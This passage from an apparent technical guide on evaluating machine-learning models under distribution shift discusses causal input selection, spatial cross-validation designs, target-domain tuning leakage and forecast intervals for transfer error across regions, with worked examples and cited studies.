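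The causal models did not hold their accuracy better either. Their shift gap was significantly worse than that of models with every input in seven tasks, and better in only one, predicting deaths in hospital. In that task, the causal model predicted the most common outcome for nearly everyone. Causal models did this in seven of the 16 tasks. A model that hardly uses its inputs can have a stable score, but that is not evidence that the inputs are reliable.

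In theory, anti-causal inputs should be the riskiest to use, because their relation to the outcome may change between domains. In the five tasks that had such inputs, models using them alone did no better than a constant guess in the source domain, and in two of those tasks they did extremely badly in the target domain. Adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones still improved accuracy in the target domain in all five tasks.

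Algorithms also did not find better inputs than the researchers had. ICP returned any causes at all in only one of six tasks. An older method, the PC algorithm, returned causes in four of 14. It listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though Nastl and Hardt regard it as a consequence. They also ran IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and none improved on standard models trained with the arguably causal inputs.

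Some of the hand-made classifications are probably wrong, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. To see if this mattered, they removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random sets of inputs for each task. The conclusion changed in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. There, leaving out the skill the question tested raised accuracy in the target. But that skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, so the exception does not favour causal predictors.

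A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the causal models used very few inputs: five of 7,491 in the two intensive-care tasks. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) retested eight of the tasks with the same classifications. The table gives average accuracy for boosted trees.

| Inputs | Source | Target | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | −11.3 points |
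| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | −8.1 points |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | −8.2 points |

Almost all of the loss comes from the strictest selection, which excludes even inputs whose causal role is merely uncertain. Going from the arguably causal inputs to the full set adds only 0.3 points in the target and leaves the shift gap about the same, so the remaining inputs helped little and did no visible harm on these tasks.

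In the same comparison, IRM averaged 64.9% accuracy in the target domain, against 73.3% for an ordinary neural network. Its shift gap was smaller, at 6.3 points against 10.4, but it was less accurate in both domains. These averages come from randomly chosen training settings, so careful tuning might narrow the difference.

### Did the causal inputs themselves shift?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the experiment did not meet the theory's conditions. Nastl and Hardt plot in their appendix how much each input's relation to the outcome changed between domains. Machlanski and colleagues examined income, public health coverage and voting, three of the tasks with the largest differences between causal models and models using every input.

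Many of the inputs classed as causal or arguably causal were among those that shifted the most, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulty with vision in the health coverage task. Many non-causal inputs hardly shifted at all. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or hidden variables were affecting the outcome. Either way, it is unsurprising that a model with many stable non-causal inputs did better.

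They also ran a small simulation. The outcome depended on one causal input, x, and on several inputs that they labelled non-causal, r:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

In training, s was 1. When s stayed at 1 in the test, the model with every input predicted better, and when s changed to −1, the model with x alone did. This confirms that a causal predictor can do better, but the simulation's design guarantees the result. In the same equation, r could be a set of causes whose effects reversed, and the model with x alone would still predict better. The simulation shows the value of inputs whose relationship to the outcome is stable, whether or not they are causes.

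The plots are stronger evidence, but they cover only three of the 16 tasks, and a shift in an input's relation to the outcome doesn't prove that the input was misclassified. A genuine cause can have an unstable relation to the outcome if another cause is missing from the data, as with rainfall when fertiliser isn't recorded. Causal effects can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

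The two papers are largely compatible. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory, only that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. They show that choosing inputs by expert judgement about causes, the method most developers could use, brought no benefit on these tasks. Machlanski and colleagues give a good explanation of why the assumptions failed. But the explanation does not make the rule more useful, because a developer preparing a model for a new region cannot plot how each input will shift there without outcomes from that region, and using those outcomes to choose the inputs would be leakage. The developer can only check stability among the training domains, which may not include the change that occurs in the new region.

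These tasks may also not have been demanding enough. In the worked example, noise has to increase sixfold before the causal predictor wins, and a benchmark may be too mild to expose inputs that would fail under a larger shift. Machlanski and colleagues make a similar point. The 16 tasks therefore cannot rule out a benefit under severe shifts, but that is not evidence that the benefit exists. Nastl and Hardt put the burden on supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where those methods work. They suggest two candidates, including predicting hospital deaths after a change in the hospital's record system.

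### When a cause is missing

If a cause is missing from the data, a non-causal input can stand in for it. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show why this matters with a model of four independent sources of variation, each with variance 1. The outcome has an observed cause, C, and a hidden one, H. A third variable, P, does not affect the outcome but reflects H, as a laboratory measurement might reflect a patient's underlying condition:

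Y = H + C + e

P = H − C + v

Without any shift, the best predictor from C and P is 1.5C + 0.5P. Its error, 0.5H + e − 0.5v, has a variance of 1.5. The best predictor from C alone captures none of H and has an error variance of 2. The table applies both predictors to target domains with different shifts.

| Change in the target | Squared error, C alone | Squared error, C and P |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
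| Average of H rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in P | 2.0 | 2.5 |

When the hidden cause H shifts, the model restricted to causes is less robust than the model that also uses P, because P picks up half of the change. The restriction helps only when the link between P and H breaks down. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) would not solve the problem, because when the average of H differs between training domains, no set of observed inputs has the same relationship to the outcome in every domain.

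Reddy and colleagues argue that this is what happened in the 16 tasks. They suspect hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the outcome and differs between domains. For example, when a model predicts who receives food stamps, a state's economic policies may influence both household income and eligibility. They measured covariate shift, concept shift and label shift in all eight datasets they examined. Hidden confounding would produce this mixture, but so would several separate changes, and their list of possible hidden variables came from a language model. Their explanation is plausible, and their simulations show that it can work, but they have not shown that hidden confounding caused these results.

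Zuo and Wang propose deciding for each target domain whether to keep P. Extra noise makes P more variable relative to C, which a developer can see from the target's inputs without waiting for outcomes. Their method learns from many training domains which of these patterns mean that an input has become unreliable. It beat fixed choices of inputs in simulations, but the gains on census income data were small. The method also can't distinguish two shifts that look the same in the inputs but call for different choices.

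### Causal methods that keep all the inputs

More recent tests have found some benefit from causal ideas when researchers use them to adjust a model instead of to discard inputs. The largest of these is Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They used records of 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases from the United States, Europe and China. Anchor regression keeps every input but adds a penalty to the ordinary sum of squared errors:

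Σᵢ rᵢ² + (γ − 1) Σₑ nₑ r̄ₑ²

Here rᵢ is the error on observation i, r̄ₑ is the average error in database e, and nₑ is the number of observations in that database. When γ is 1, the penalty disappears. Larger values of γ penalise the model more for predicting consistently too high or too low in any one database, and in theory protect it against larger shifts of the same kind as those among the training databases.

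One task was to predict creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With boosted trees, the penalty reduced squared error by around 1% for four of the databases and around 3% for a Chinese children's hospital, whose data differed most from the training data. These small gains are still valuable because, for several databases, a developer training only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match the model with the penalty as to match the model without it.

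However, the best value of γ is hard to choose in advance. Choosing it by leaving out one training database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual hospitals. Local data were also a strong alternative, since fewer than 100 patients from the children's hospital were enough to train a model as accurate as the best one trained on outside data.

Two other studies give similar evidence. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes models trained on patients aged 75 or under and tested on older ones. A version with only causal inputs predicted well, but one that also had non-causal inputs predicted better. *CAFE* (2026) used approximate causal structure to guide how it built new inputs from US census data. Its models kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of their original performance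 when moved from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a rival method that built inputs from correlations did worse than using the raw data. This is evidence that causal guidance works better than one alternative, but it does not show that leaving out non-causal inputs would help.

Causal knowledge can also reduce how much target data a developer needs. Kostin and colleagues start with several models, each trained on a set of inputs that might be invariant, and use a few target outcomes to choose among them. The number of outcomes required is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in squared error between the best model and its rivals. A large shift makes unstable models much worse than stable ones, so a few outcomes can be enough. When Δ is small, no method can reliably pick the best model from so little data, although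 a wrong choice then adds less error.

For a backtest, the most useful contribution may be a way to decide which changes to test. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2025 reply, recommends drawing a diagram of how each variable arises and marking the steps that could differ between domains. One of its examples is a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking and weight loss. If a health service starts to screen more people, doctors will diagnose some patients earlier, before they have lost much weight. Weight loss then becomes a weaker sign of cancer, while the effect of smoking on the lungs stays the same. A developer who expects wider screening could therefore hold out a region or period in which screening was already more common, since a random choice of hospitals might not include this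 change.

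## How should the training and test regions be separated?

Developers must also decide how far the test data should be from the training data. Nearby places tend to resemble each other, so a test field beside a training field is an easy case. That is a fair test if the model will be used to fill small gaps in an existing survey, but not if it will be used to predict harvests in a country with no data.

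### Why nearby test points are easy

Statisticians call the resemblance between nearby places spatial autocorrelation. A standard way to measure it is to take pairs of places a distance h apart and compute half the average squared difference between their values:

V(h) = ½ × average of (z(s) − z(s + h))²

Here z(s) is the value at place s, such as a maize yield. V(h) is usually small for neighbours and rises with distance until it levels off at a distance called the range. Beyond the range, the value at one place helps little in predicting the value at the other.

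A random split scatters test points among training points. If yields are correlated between fields up to 100 km apart and most test fields have a training field within 5 km, a model can score well by inferring a field's rough location and predicting yields like those of nearby training fields, without learning how rainfall affects yield. A model that does this will fail where there are no training fields nearby. Leaving coordinates out of the inputs does not prevent this, because climate and terrain variables together can identify a location.

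### Four ways to separate the data

| Design | What the developer removes from training | Deployment question |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one region out | All records from one country or city | How will the model do in a region with no data? |
| Spatial blocks | All records in one block of the map | How will it do in large unsampled gaps? |
| Blocks with a buffer | The block and everything within d km of it | How will it do at least d km from any data? |
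| Region and period together | All records from the region, and all records from the test period onward | How will it do next year in a new region? |

The simplest design is to train on all regions but one and test on the one left out, as Adjei did for maize in five African countries. This does not guarantee that test fields are far from training fields, since a Tanzanian test field can lie just across the border from a Kenyan training field.

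Blocks provide more test units than countries do. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) lists three ways to draw them: along existing boundaries, as a regular grid, or as automatically generated clusters. But test points near the edge of a block may have close neighbours in the training data, and in a square block 150 km wide, a quarter of the area lies within 10 km of the edge. A buffer around the block removes those neighbours and is the spatial counterpart of purging in finance. In the most thorough version, the developer tests one point at a time, drops all training data within a circle around it, and repeats the test with larger circles.

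The last design treats the data as a grid of regions and periods. Suppose a developer has maize records from five countries over five years, 2018 to 2022, and wants to test on Rwanda in 2022. Earlier Rwandan records would reveal lasting features such as soil and farming practice, and records from Tanzania in 2022 could reveal a drought that also affected Rwanda. Removing all Rwandan records and all 2022 records from the training data leaves 16 of the 25 country-years for training and one for the test. The developer can use the other eight for two more tests of the same model. The four from Rwanda in 2018 to 2021 test it on a new place in a known period, and the four from the other countries in 2022 test it on a new period in known places.

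### Forest biomass in central Africa

*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the choice of design can matter. The researchers predicted forest biomass, the weight of living trees above ground, from 9 satellite variables and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil. Their data came from logging inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries, averaged over squares 1 km wide, of which 28,225 remained after filtering. Biomass was correlated between squares up to about 120 km apart, so they grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time.

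| Test of the model | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenths of the data | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always guessing the training average | – | 82.0 |

R² here is the squared correlation between predictions and measurements, so unlike Adjei's version it cannot fall below zero. The model appears to explain half the variation in biomass in the random test, but it barely improves on guessing the average in the spatial test.

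Even the clusters left some test squares close to training squares. Ploton and colleagues therefore tested single squares with buffers of increasing size. R² was 0.50 with no buffer, about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km.

They then trained a second model on only each square's coordinates, and it did about as well as the first at every buffer size. They also did the reverse, using the satellite and environmental variables to predict a square's location to within about 25 km. These results suggest that the original model had mainly learned where each square was. The team found the same pattern in a published world map of nematode worms. Its makers had reported an R² of 0.86 on a random test, and a model using only coordinates reached 0.80.

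Analysts often check a model's errors for spatial patterns, but that check would have missed this problem. The errors from the random test had no spatial pattern because the model's predictions already reproduced the one in the data.

### When spatial validation is too pessimistic

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue that such tests measure the wrong thing when the aim is to map an area that already has data. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. For each of three sampling patterns, they drew 500 training points, trained a model and estimated its error by several methods, and they repeated this 500 times.

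Ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training points were evenly or randomly spread, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Cross-validation with spatial clusters or buffers was too pessimistic under all three patterns, and severely so with buffers.

The reason is the distance between the test points and the training data. The study area measured 928 by 1,642 km, so with 500 randomly placed points, a typical location is only about 28 km from the nearest one. The buffered test removed all training data within 350 km of each test point, which is a quarter of the map for a point near the middle. The test was therefore much harder than the mapping task, and it often forced the model to predict in conditions missing from the remaining training data. In their review of blocking methods in ecology, Roberts and colleagues (2017) had already warned that blocks can force a model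 to extrapolate in this way.

Wadoux and colleagues recommend probability sampling instead. After training the model, the developer picks new test locations at random from the whole area and measures the outcome at each. Random selection makes the average squared error at these locations an unbiased estimate of the average over the map, however strong the autocorrelation. Some locations will be close to training points, in the same proportion as on the map. The drawback is that somebody has to visit each location to take the measurement.

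The objection does not vindicate the biomass model, because its training squares lay in dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues themselves found random tests too optimistic for data arranged this way. But it does mean that the R² near zero applies to places more than 100 km from any inventory, not to the whole map. Ploton and colleagues had already drawn a map that gives each location the R² found at its distance from the data. They also discarded test squares whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so simple extrapolation is unlikely to explain the fall in R², though some combinations of conditions may still have been new to the model.

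The dispute is partly about whether researchers are judging a map or a model. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023), a simulation study, treats the two as separate questions and does not assume that its findings about models apply to maps. Wadoux and colleagues reply that nobody has properly defined what it means to validate a mapping model. A developer can avoid this difficulty by naming the places where the model will be used and estimating its error there.

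### Matching the test to its use

If the place of use is known, the test can copy its distances. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes an early version of this idea, which tests one point at a time. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, developed a faster version for large datasets:

1. For each place where the model will make a prediction, find the distance to the nearest training point.
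2. Divide the training points into test groups in many different ways, from a few large clusters to many small ones.
3. For each division, find the distance from every held-out point to the nearest point still in training.
4. Keep the division whose distances best match those in step 1.

If the training points are not clustered relative to the places of use, the method uses a random split. Otherwise it measures the match by the Wasserstein distance, W. For two lists of equal length, W is the average absolute difference between entries in the same position after each list is sorted from smallest to largest. The distances below are invented.

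| | Distance to nearest training point (km) | W |
|---|---|---|
| In actual use | 5, 20, 40, 60 | – |
| Random split | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 28.75 |
| Large blocks | 60, 80, 100, 120 | 58.75 |
| Small clusters | 5, 15, 45, 60 | 2.50 |

The random split is too easy and the large blocks are too hard, so the method would choose the small clusters. In simulations on the Iberian Peninsula, the method's estimates were reasonably accurate under all five sampling patterns tested, and they tended to be more accurate when W was lower.

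Matching works less well for a region unlike any in the training data. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the Amazon simulation and added a case where the model predicted in a separate region. Matched tests were reliable in the other cases, but random, spatial and matched tests all underestimated the error in the separate region. Holding out part of the training area can reproduce the distance to a new region, but not conditions that the training area lacks. The researchers advise restricting any claim about accuracy to the "area of applicability", the places whose inputs differ from the training data no more than the test cases did. In a backtest across regions, even a strict spatial hold-out may therefore underestimate the error in the next region.

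Distance is also only one of the things that can differ. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, studied a model that maps nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany. Half of its 503 monitoring stations stand in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is harder to predict. Brenning and Suesse keep all the test cases but weight them:

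estimated error = Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ

Lᵢ is the squared error on test case i. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are set so that the weighted test cases have the same mix of distances, population densities and other conditions as the country as a whole.

As a rough example, suppose the squared error is 3 in the densest 2% of the country and 1 elsewhere. The unweighted average over the stations is 2, but the average over the country is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 1, or 1.04. The typical error is the square root of the average, so it is 28% lower over the country than over the stations. In the German data, the weighted estimates were typically 15% to 35% lower than the others. Even the random test was probably too pessimistic there, whereas it was too optimistic for forest biomass.

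Nobody knows the true error across Germany, so the evidence that the weighted figure is closer to it comes from simulations. When the simulated samples favoured certain conditions, weighting nearly eliminated the bias, but matching distances alone did not. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. The German estimate had an effective sample size of only 63 because it relied heavily on the few rural stations. Weighting also can't represent conditions that are missing from the test cases.

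### How close are the test photographs?

Developers of image models can face the same problem even if they never divided a map into training and test regions. In image geolocation, a model predicts where a photograph was taken. In *X Marks the Spot*, Wei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from each test photograph to the nearest training location in several widely used datasets.

| Test set | Training set | Median distance | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
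|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC4k | YFCC-44M | Under 1 m | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Im2GPS3k | YFCC-44M | 22 m | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| OSV-5M | OSV-5M | 4.3 km | 0.1% | 86.4% |

The first two test sets and YFCC-44M all come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where people post photographs of the same landmarks taken from the same spots. Wei and colleagues had already removed the test photographs themselves from YFCC-44M, but removing duplicates does little to separate the locations because other photographs of the same places can remain.

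One version of their model placed 30.1% of YFCC4k photographs within 1 km of the right spot, but only 0.27% of those in OSV-5M. Within 200 km, it did better on OSV-5M (69.4% against 58.3%), so YFCC4k is not easier in general. The datasets also contain different kinds of photograph, so overlap may not account for the whole difference at 1 km. But the model still placed 28.4% of YFCC4k photographs within 1 km when the researchers allowed it to answer only with one of 100,000 locations from the training set, which suggests that overlap matters a great deal.

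The right dataset depends on how the model will be used. For a service that sorts holiday photographs, a test full of familiar landmarks may be realistic. A developer who wants to know whether the model can locate a street it has never seen needs the separation in OSV-5M, where the official split puts a 1 km buffer between training and test images. However, OSV-5M does not test performance in new regions, because 86.4% of its test photographs have a training location within 25 km.

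### Choosing settings without the target region

Even a well-separated region stops being a clean test once its results influence the model, including through the choice of settings such as how long to train and how many inputs to keep. Like choosing among finished models by their test results, this favors settings that scored well by chance. It also fits the model to a region that is supposed to be new to it.

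Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that many earlier papers on domain generalization did not explain how they had chosen their settings, so readers could not rule out that the test data had influenced the choice. In 2020 they built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets, to compare nine training methods under equal conditions. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, then chose among them in three ways. The table gives average accuracy on the test domains for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM).

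| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Examples from the target domain | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM is ahead only in the last row, because of one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between images and labels changes from one domain to another. Choosing settings on the target raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 51.8% to 70.2% for IRM, and from 52.0% to 58.5% for ordinary training. On the other six datasets, ordinary training still averaged 70.7%, against about 69% for IRM. A researcher who tuned on the target could have reported a large gain on Colored MNIST, but nobody could get that gain in a new domain without labelled data from it.

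Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept tuning on the target data as a valid benchmark. They recommend that anyone who reports results obtained this way disclose the tuning and limit access to the target data. They also recommend that every new method come with a rule for choosing its settings. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three ways of choosing settings.

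The methods in the first two rows are both legitimate but rest on different assumptions. Held-out examples from the training domains are a good guide if the target resembles those domains. Leaving out whole domains imitates the move to a new one, but each trial model trains on one fewer domain. Leaving out domains scored worse in DomainBed, although most of the 3.2-point difference for ordinary training again came from Colored MNIST. It can also fail when the target is unusual. In the intensive-care study, it led to too weak a penalty for the hospitals that differed most from the rest.

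For the maize data, a clean procedure would set Rwanda aside. The developer would choose the settings by leaving out Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania in turn, retrain on all four with the best settings, and test once on Rwanda. To test on every country, the developer would run the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, five times. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer give similar advice for maps. They prefer a separate test set because using the same cross-validation to tune a model and to report its accuracy leaks information.

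### A short design checklist

1. Name the places and dates where the model will be used, and measure how far they are from the nearest training data.
2. Choose blocks and buffers that reproduce those distances. For a new region in a future year, withhold the region's whole history and everyone's data from the test period onward.
3. Compare conditions as well as distances. Reweight the test cases if their mix is wrong, and make no claim about conditions that the test does not contain.
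4. Fix the design before seeing any scores, since moving from a random to a spatial split can change R² from 0.53 to 0.14.
5. Choose the model's settings using the training regions only.
6. Publish the test-to-training distances with the score, along with the score of a model that has only coordinates.
7. Use the held-out region once. If its result leads to changes in the model, find another region for the final test.
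8. Where the budget allows, collect a random sample of outcomes from the place of use.

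## How is robustness measured, and how certain is the figure?

A clean test on Rwanda measures only the model's error in Rwanda. A developer who plans to use the model in a sixth country also needs to know how different the error could be there. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for using the errors in domains already tested to calculate a range that will contain the error in a new domain with at least a stated probability. With only five countries, that probability is low, no matter how many fields each country supplies.

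### Three measures of transfer

In an invented example, a model trained to predict maize yields in country A has a typical error of 2.0 tonnes per hectare in country D. This is its transfer error. It matters directly to a grain buyer in D, but it does not show whether the model is poor or D's harvests are hard to predict.

The other two measures divide the transfer error by the error of a model trained on data from D. Normalised transfer error uses the best of several kinds of model. If that model has an error of 1.0, the normalised transfer error is 2.0/1.0, or 2.0. Transfer deterioration uses the same kind of model as the transferred one, retrained on D. If the retrained model has an error of 1.2, the deterioration is 2.0/1.2, or about 1.7.

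| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer error | e(f_A, D) | How wrong will the model be in D? |
| Normalised transfer error | e(f_A, D) / min over g of e(g_D, D) | How far is it from the best available model trained on D? |
| Transfer deterioration | e(f_A, D) / e(f_D, D) | How much would retraining this model on D help? |

In the formulas, e(f_A, D) is the average error that model f, trained on A, makes on D's records, and g stands for each kind of model being compared. The 2025 version of the paper renames the second measure "transfer shortfall". In an earlier version, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) recommend the first two measures for choosing between models and the third for judging the value of data from the target.

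Transfer deterioration is a poor basis for choosing a model. A model that predicted three tonnes for every field would have a deterioration of exactly 1, because retraining would not change it. Both ratios also score the local model on its own training records, which makes it look better than it would on new fields. The ratios therefore overstate the benefit of local data, especially for flexible models that can memorise those records. The target drop in the earlier four-cell comparison avoids this problem by testing the local model on held-out data.

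All three measures describe robustness, since the model does not change before the test. But the method for calculating the range works for any score computed from the training domains and the target. That includes measures of adaptability, such as the error of a model that has first learned from 100 of D's fields.

### The transfer matrix

Training a model in one country and testing it in one other is weak evidence of robustness. Wu, one of the paper's co-authors, points out in his dissertation, *Computational Methods in Economics* (2026), that a very low error may be luck, and that a researcher who can choose the pair of countries may choose one that makes the model look good. The alternative is to train the model in each country, test it in all the others and put the errors in a matrix.

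| | Tested in A | Tested in B | Tested in C | Tested in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained in A** | (0.6) | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| **Trained in B** | 0.8 | (0.7) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| **Trained in C** | 0.9 | 1.0 | (0.8) | 2.4 |
| **Trained in D** | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | (1.2) |

The 12 figures outside brackets are transfer errors. The figures in brackets are the errors of local models, which the method uses only as denominators. The column for D shows that every imported model does badly there. The row for D shows that D is also a poor place to train a model for use elsewhere, since its model has the highest transfer error in each of the other three countries.

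### A forecast interval for the next region

The developer wants to predict the error when a model trained on one of these countries is used in a new country, E. The calculation assumes the countries are exchangeable, so nothing known in advance distinguishes E from the others. Let n be the number of countries tested.

1. Imagine the full matrix with E included. It has n + 1 countries and (n + 1)n transfer errors. With four countries tested, that makes 20.
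2. Because any of the countries could equally well have been the new one, the error the developer will meet is equally likely to be any entry in the full matrix.
3. The developer has measured only the n(n − 1) errors that do not involve E, which is 12 of the 20. In general the measured share is (n − 1)/(n + 1).
4. Choose a high quantile τ, such as 0.95, and let U be the value that at least 95% of the measured errors do not exceed. Then at least τ(n − 1)/(n + 1) of the full matrix is at or below U, even if every unmeasured error is above it.
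5. Let V be the value that marks off this same share of the full matrix. V is the same whichever country is the new one, so by step 2 the new error is at or below V with at least that probability. U is never lower than V, so the same holds for U.

If the developer trains on r countries at a time instead of one, the same counting gives a measured share of (n − r)/(n + 1). The guarantee for the upper limit is therefore

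P(error ≤ U) ≥ τ(n − r)/(n + 1)

For an interval with two ends, let L be the matching low quantile, the 5th percentile when τ is 0.95. The new error can miss the interval at either end, so the developer subtracts both chances of a miss from 1:

P(L ≤ error ≤ U) ≥ 2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1

The table gives the guaranteed probabilities for τ = 0.95 and r = 1. The last column uses the highest measured error as the limit instead of the 95th percentile.

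| Domains tested | Between the 5th and 95th percentiles | At or below the 95th percentile | At or below the highest measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.7% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| 44 | 81.6% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

These are minimum values for the true probability. With five domains, the chance of staying below the 95th percentile could be anywhere from 63% to 100%. The developer cannot tell where in that range it falls, and no choice of τ solves the problem. A developer who trains on one domain at a time needs at least 19 domains to guarantee a 90% probability that the next error will not exceed the highest one measured, and at least 39 to guarantee a 95% probability.

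The 2025 version gives a higher minimum for the two-ended interval, (2τ − 1)(n − r)/(n + 1), which Wu repeats. It would be 86% for 44 domains, 74% for ten and 60% for five. But this formula does not always hold. Suppose the error depends only on the test country, and a developer has tested 20 countries. The 5th and 95th percentiles are then the second-lowest and second-highest of 20 values. A new country is equally likely to take any of 21 places in the ranking, and 17 of them are inside the interval. The true probability is therefore 17/21, or 81.0%, but the formula gives a minimum of 81.4%. The proof treats the measured part of the matrix as fixed, although which errors are measured depends on which country is new. The MIT Economics *Working Papers* page still lists the March 2025 version as the latest, so a correction may yet come, but until then the older, lower figures are safer to use.

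The guarantee also depends on the number of training domains. Adjei trained on four countries and tested on the fifth, so n is 5 and r is 4. The formula guarantees only a 1/6 chance that a model trained on four of these countries will do no worse in a sixth country than in the worst of the five tests. The true chance may be much better, and would be 5/6 if the choice of training countries made no difference, but exchangeability alone cannot guarantee that. A model trained on all five countries gets no guarantee, because no country is left to test it on. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that researchers will often want to train on everything they have.

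If a developer freezes a finished model and tests it in n exchangeable regions that it has never seen, the chance that the next region is worse than all of them is 1/(n + 1). Five regions therefore give an 83% guarantee, compared with 67% when the training region is also a random draw.

### More fields do not replace more regions

These formulas don't include the number of records per region. Andrews and colleagues explain that with few records, the test measures how well a roughly estimated model transfers, and with very many, how well the best version of that model transfers. Only adding more domains improves the estimate of how errors vary between domains.

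The same is true of a simple average. Take one of the crop-mapping models from the earlier example, with an average accuracy of 75% and a standard deviation between regions of b = 5 points. If the developer tests m separate fields in each of n regions, the standard error of the average accuracy is

√((b² + w²/m)/n)

where w²/m is the sampling variance within a region. At 75% accuracy, w is about 43 points.

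| Regions | Fields per region | Total fields | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 1.5 points |

A survey of 500 fields spread over 20 regions is as informative as one of 50,000 fields in five regions. Visiting more regions usually costs more than sampling more fields in regions already covered, so this calculation can help a developer decide how to spend a test-data budget.

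With thousands of regions, the standard error of the average accuracy would be close to zero, but accuracy would still vary by about 5 points from region to region. A developer should therefore not present a confidence interval for the average as a forecast for a new region.

### The lottery study

Andrews and colleagues applied their method to predicting how people value lotteries. In a typical question, a person chooses the sure sum they value as much as a lottery with equal chances of paying $10 or nothing. The data came from 44 groups of participants, called subject pools, in 14 published papers. Each pool provided between 72 and 8,906 answers.

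The researchers compared two economic theories with two general-purpose learning methods. Expected utility theory assumes that people weigh prizes by their true probabilities, and it has one adjustable parameter for aversion to risk. Cumulative prospect theory also lets people distort probabilities, replacing p with

w(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)

When δ and γ are both 1, w(p) equals p. When γ is below 1 and δ is 1, people overweight small probabilities, as when someone pays too much for a long-shot bet. Two more parameters describe how the value of money changes with the size of gains and losses. The learning methods were kernel regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

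When the training and test answers came from the same pool, both learning methods narrowly beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. The researchers then trained each method on one pool and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs. The ranges in the table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| | Expected utility | Prospect theory | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error within a pool (forest = 1) | 1.21 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
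| Transfer error, in dollars | 2.56 to 16.41 | 2.46 to 15.99 | 2.71 to 31.39 |
| Normalised transfer error | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Transfer deterioration | 1.00 to 1.30 | 1.00 to 1.82 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

The safe formula gives each range at least an 81% chance of containing the result for a new pool. The methods are almost equal at the low end of their ranges. At the high end, the random forest's error is more than six times that of the best local model, kernel regression's is 5.33 times, and prospect theory's is less than three times. This comparison is fair to the flexible methods because, for a given pool, normalised transfer error divides every method's error by the same number.

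Overfitting to one group of people does not seem to be the main cause of the difference in transfer error. If the forest were mainly learning quirks of one group that do not apply to another, the difference should also have appeared when the researchers repeated the analysis on one study that had put almost the same 28 lotteries to people in 30 countries. Instead, the difference disappeared. The normalised transfer errors of all the methods stayed below about 1.3, and those of prospect theory and the forest were much closer together than before.

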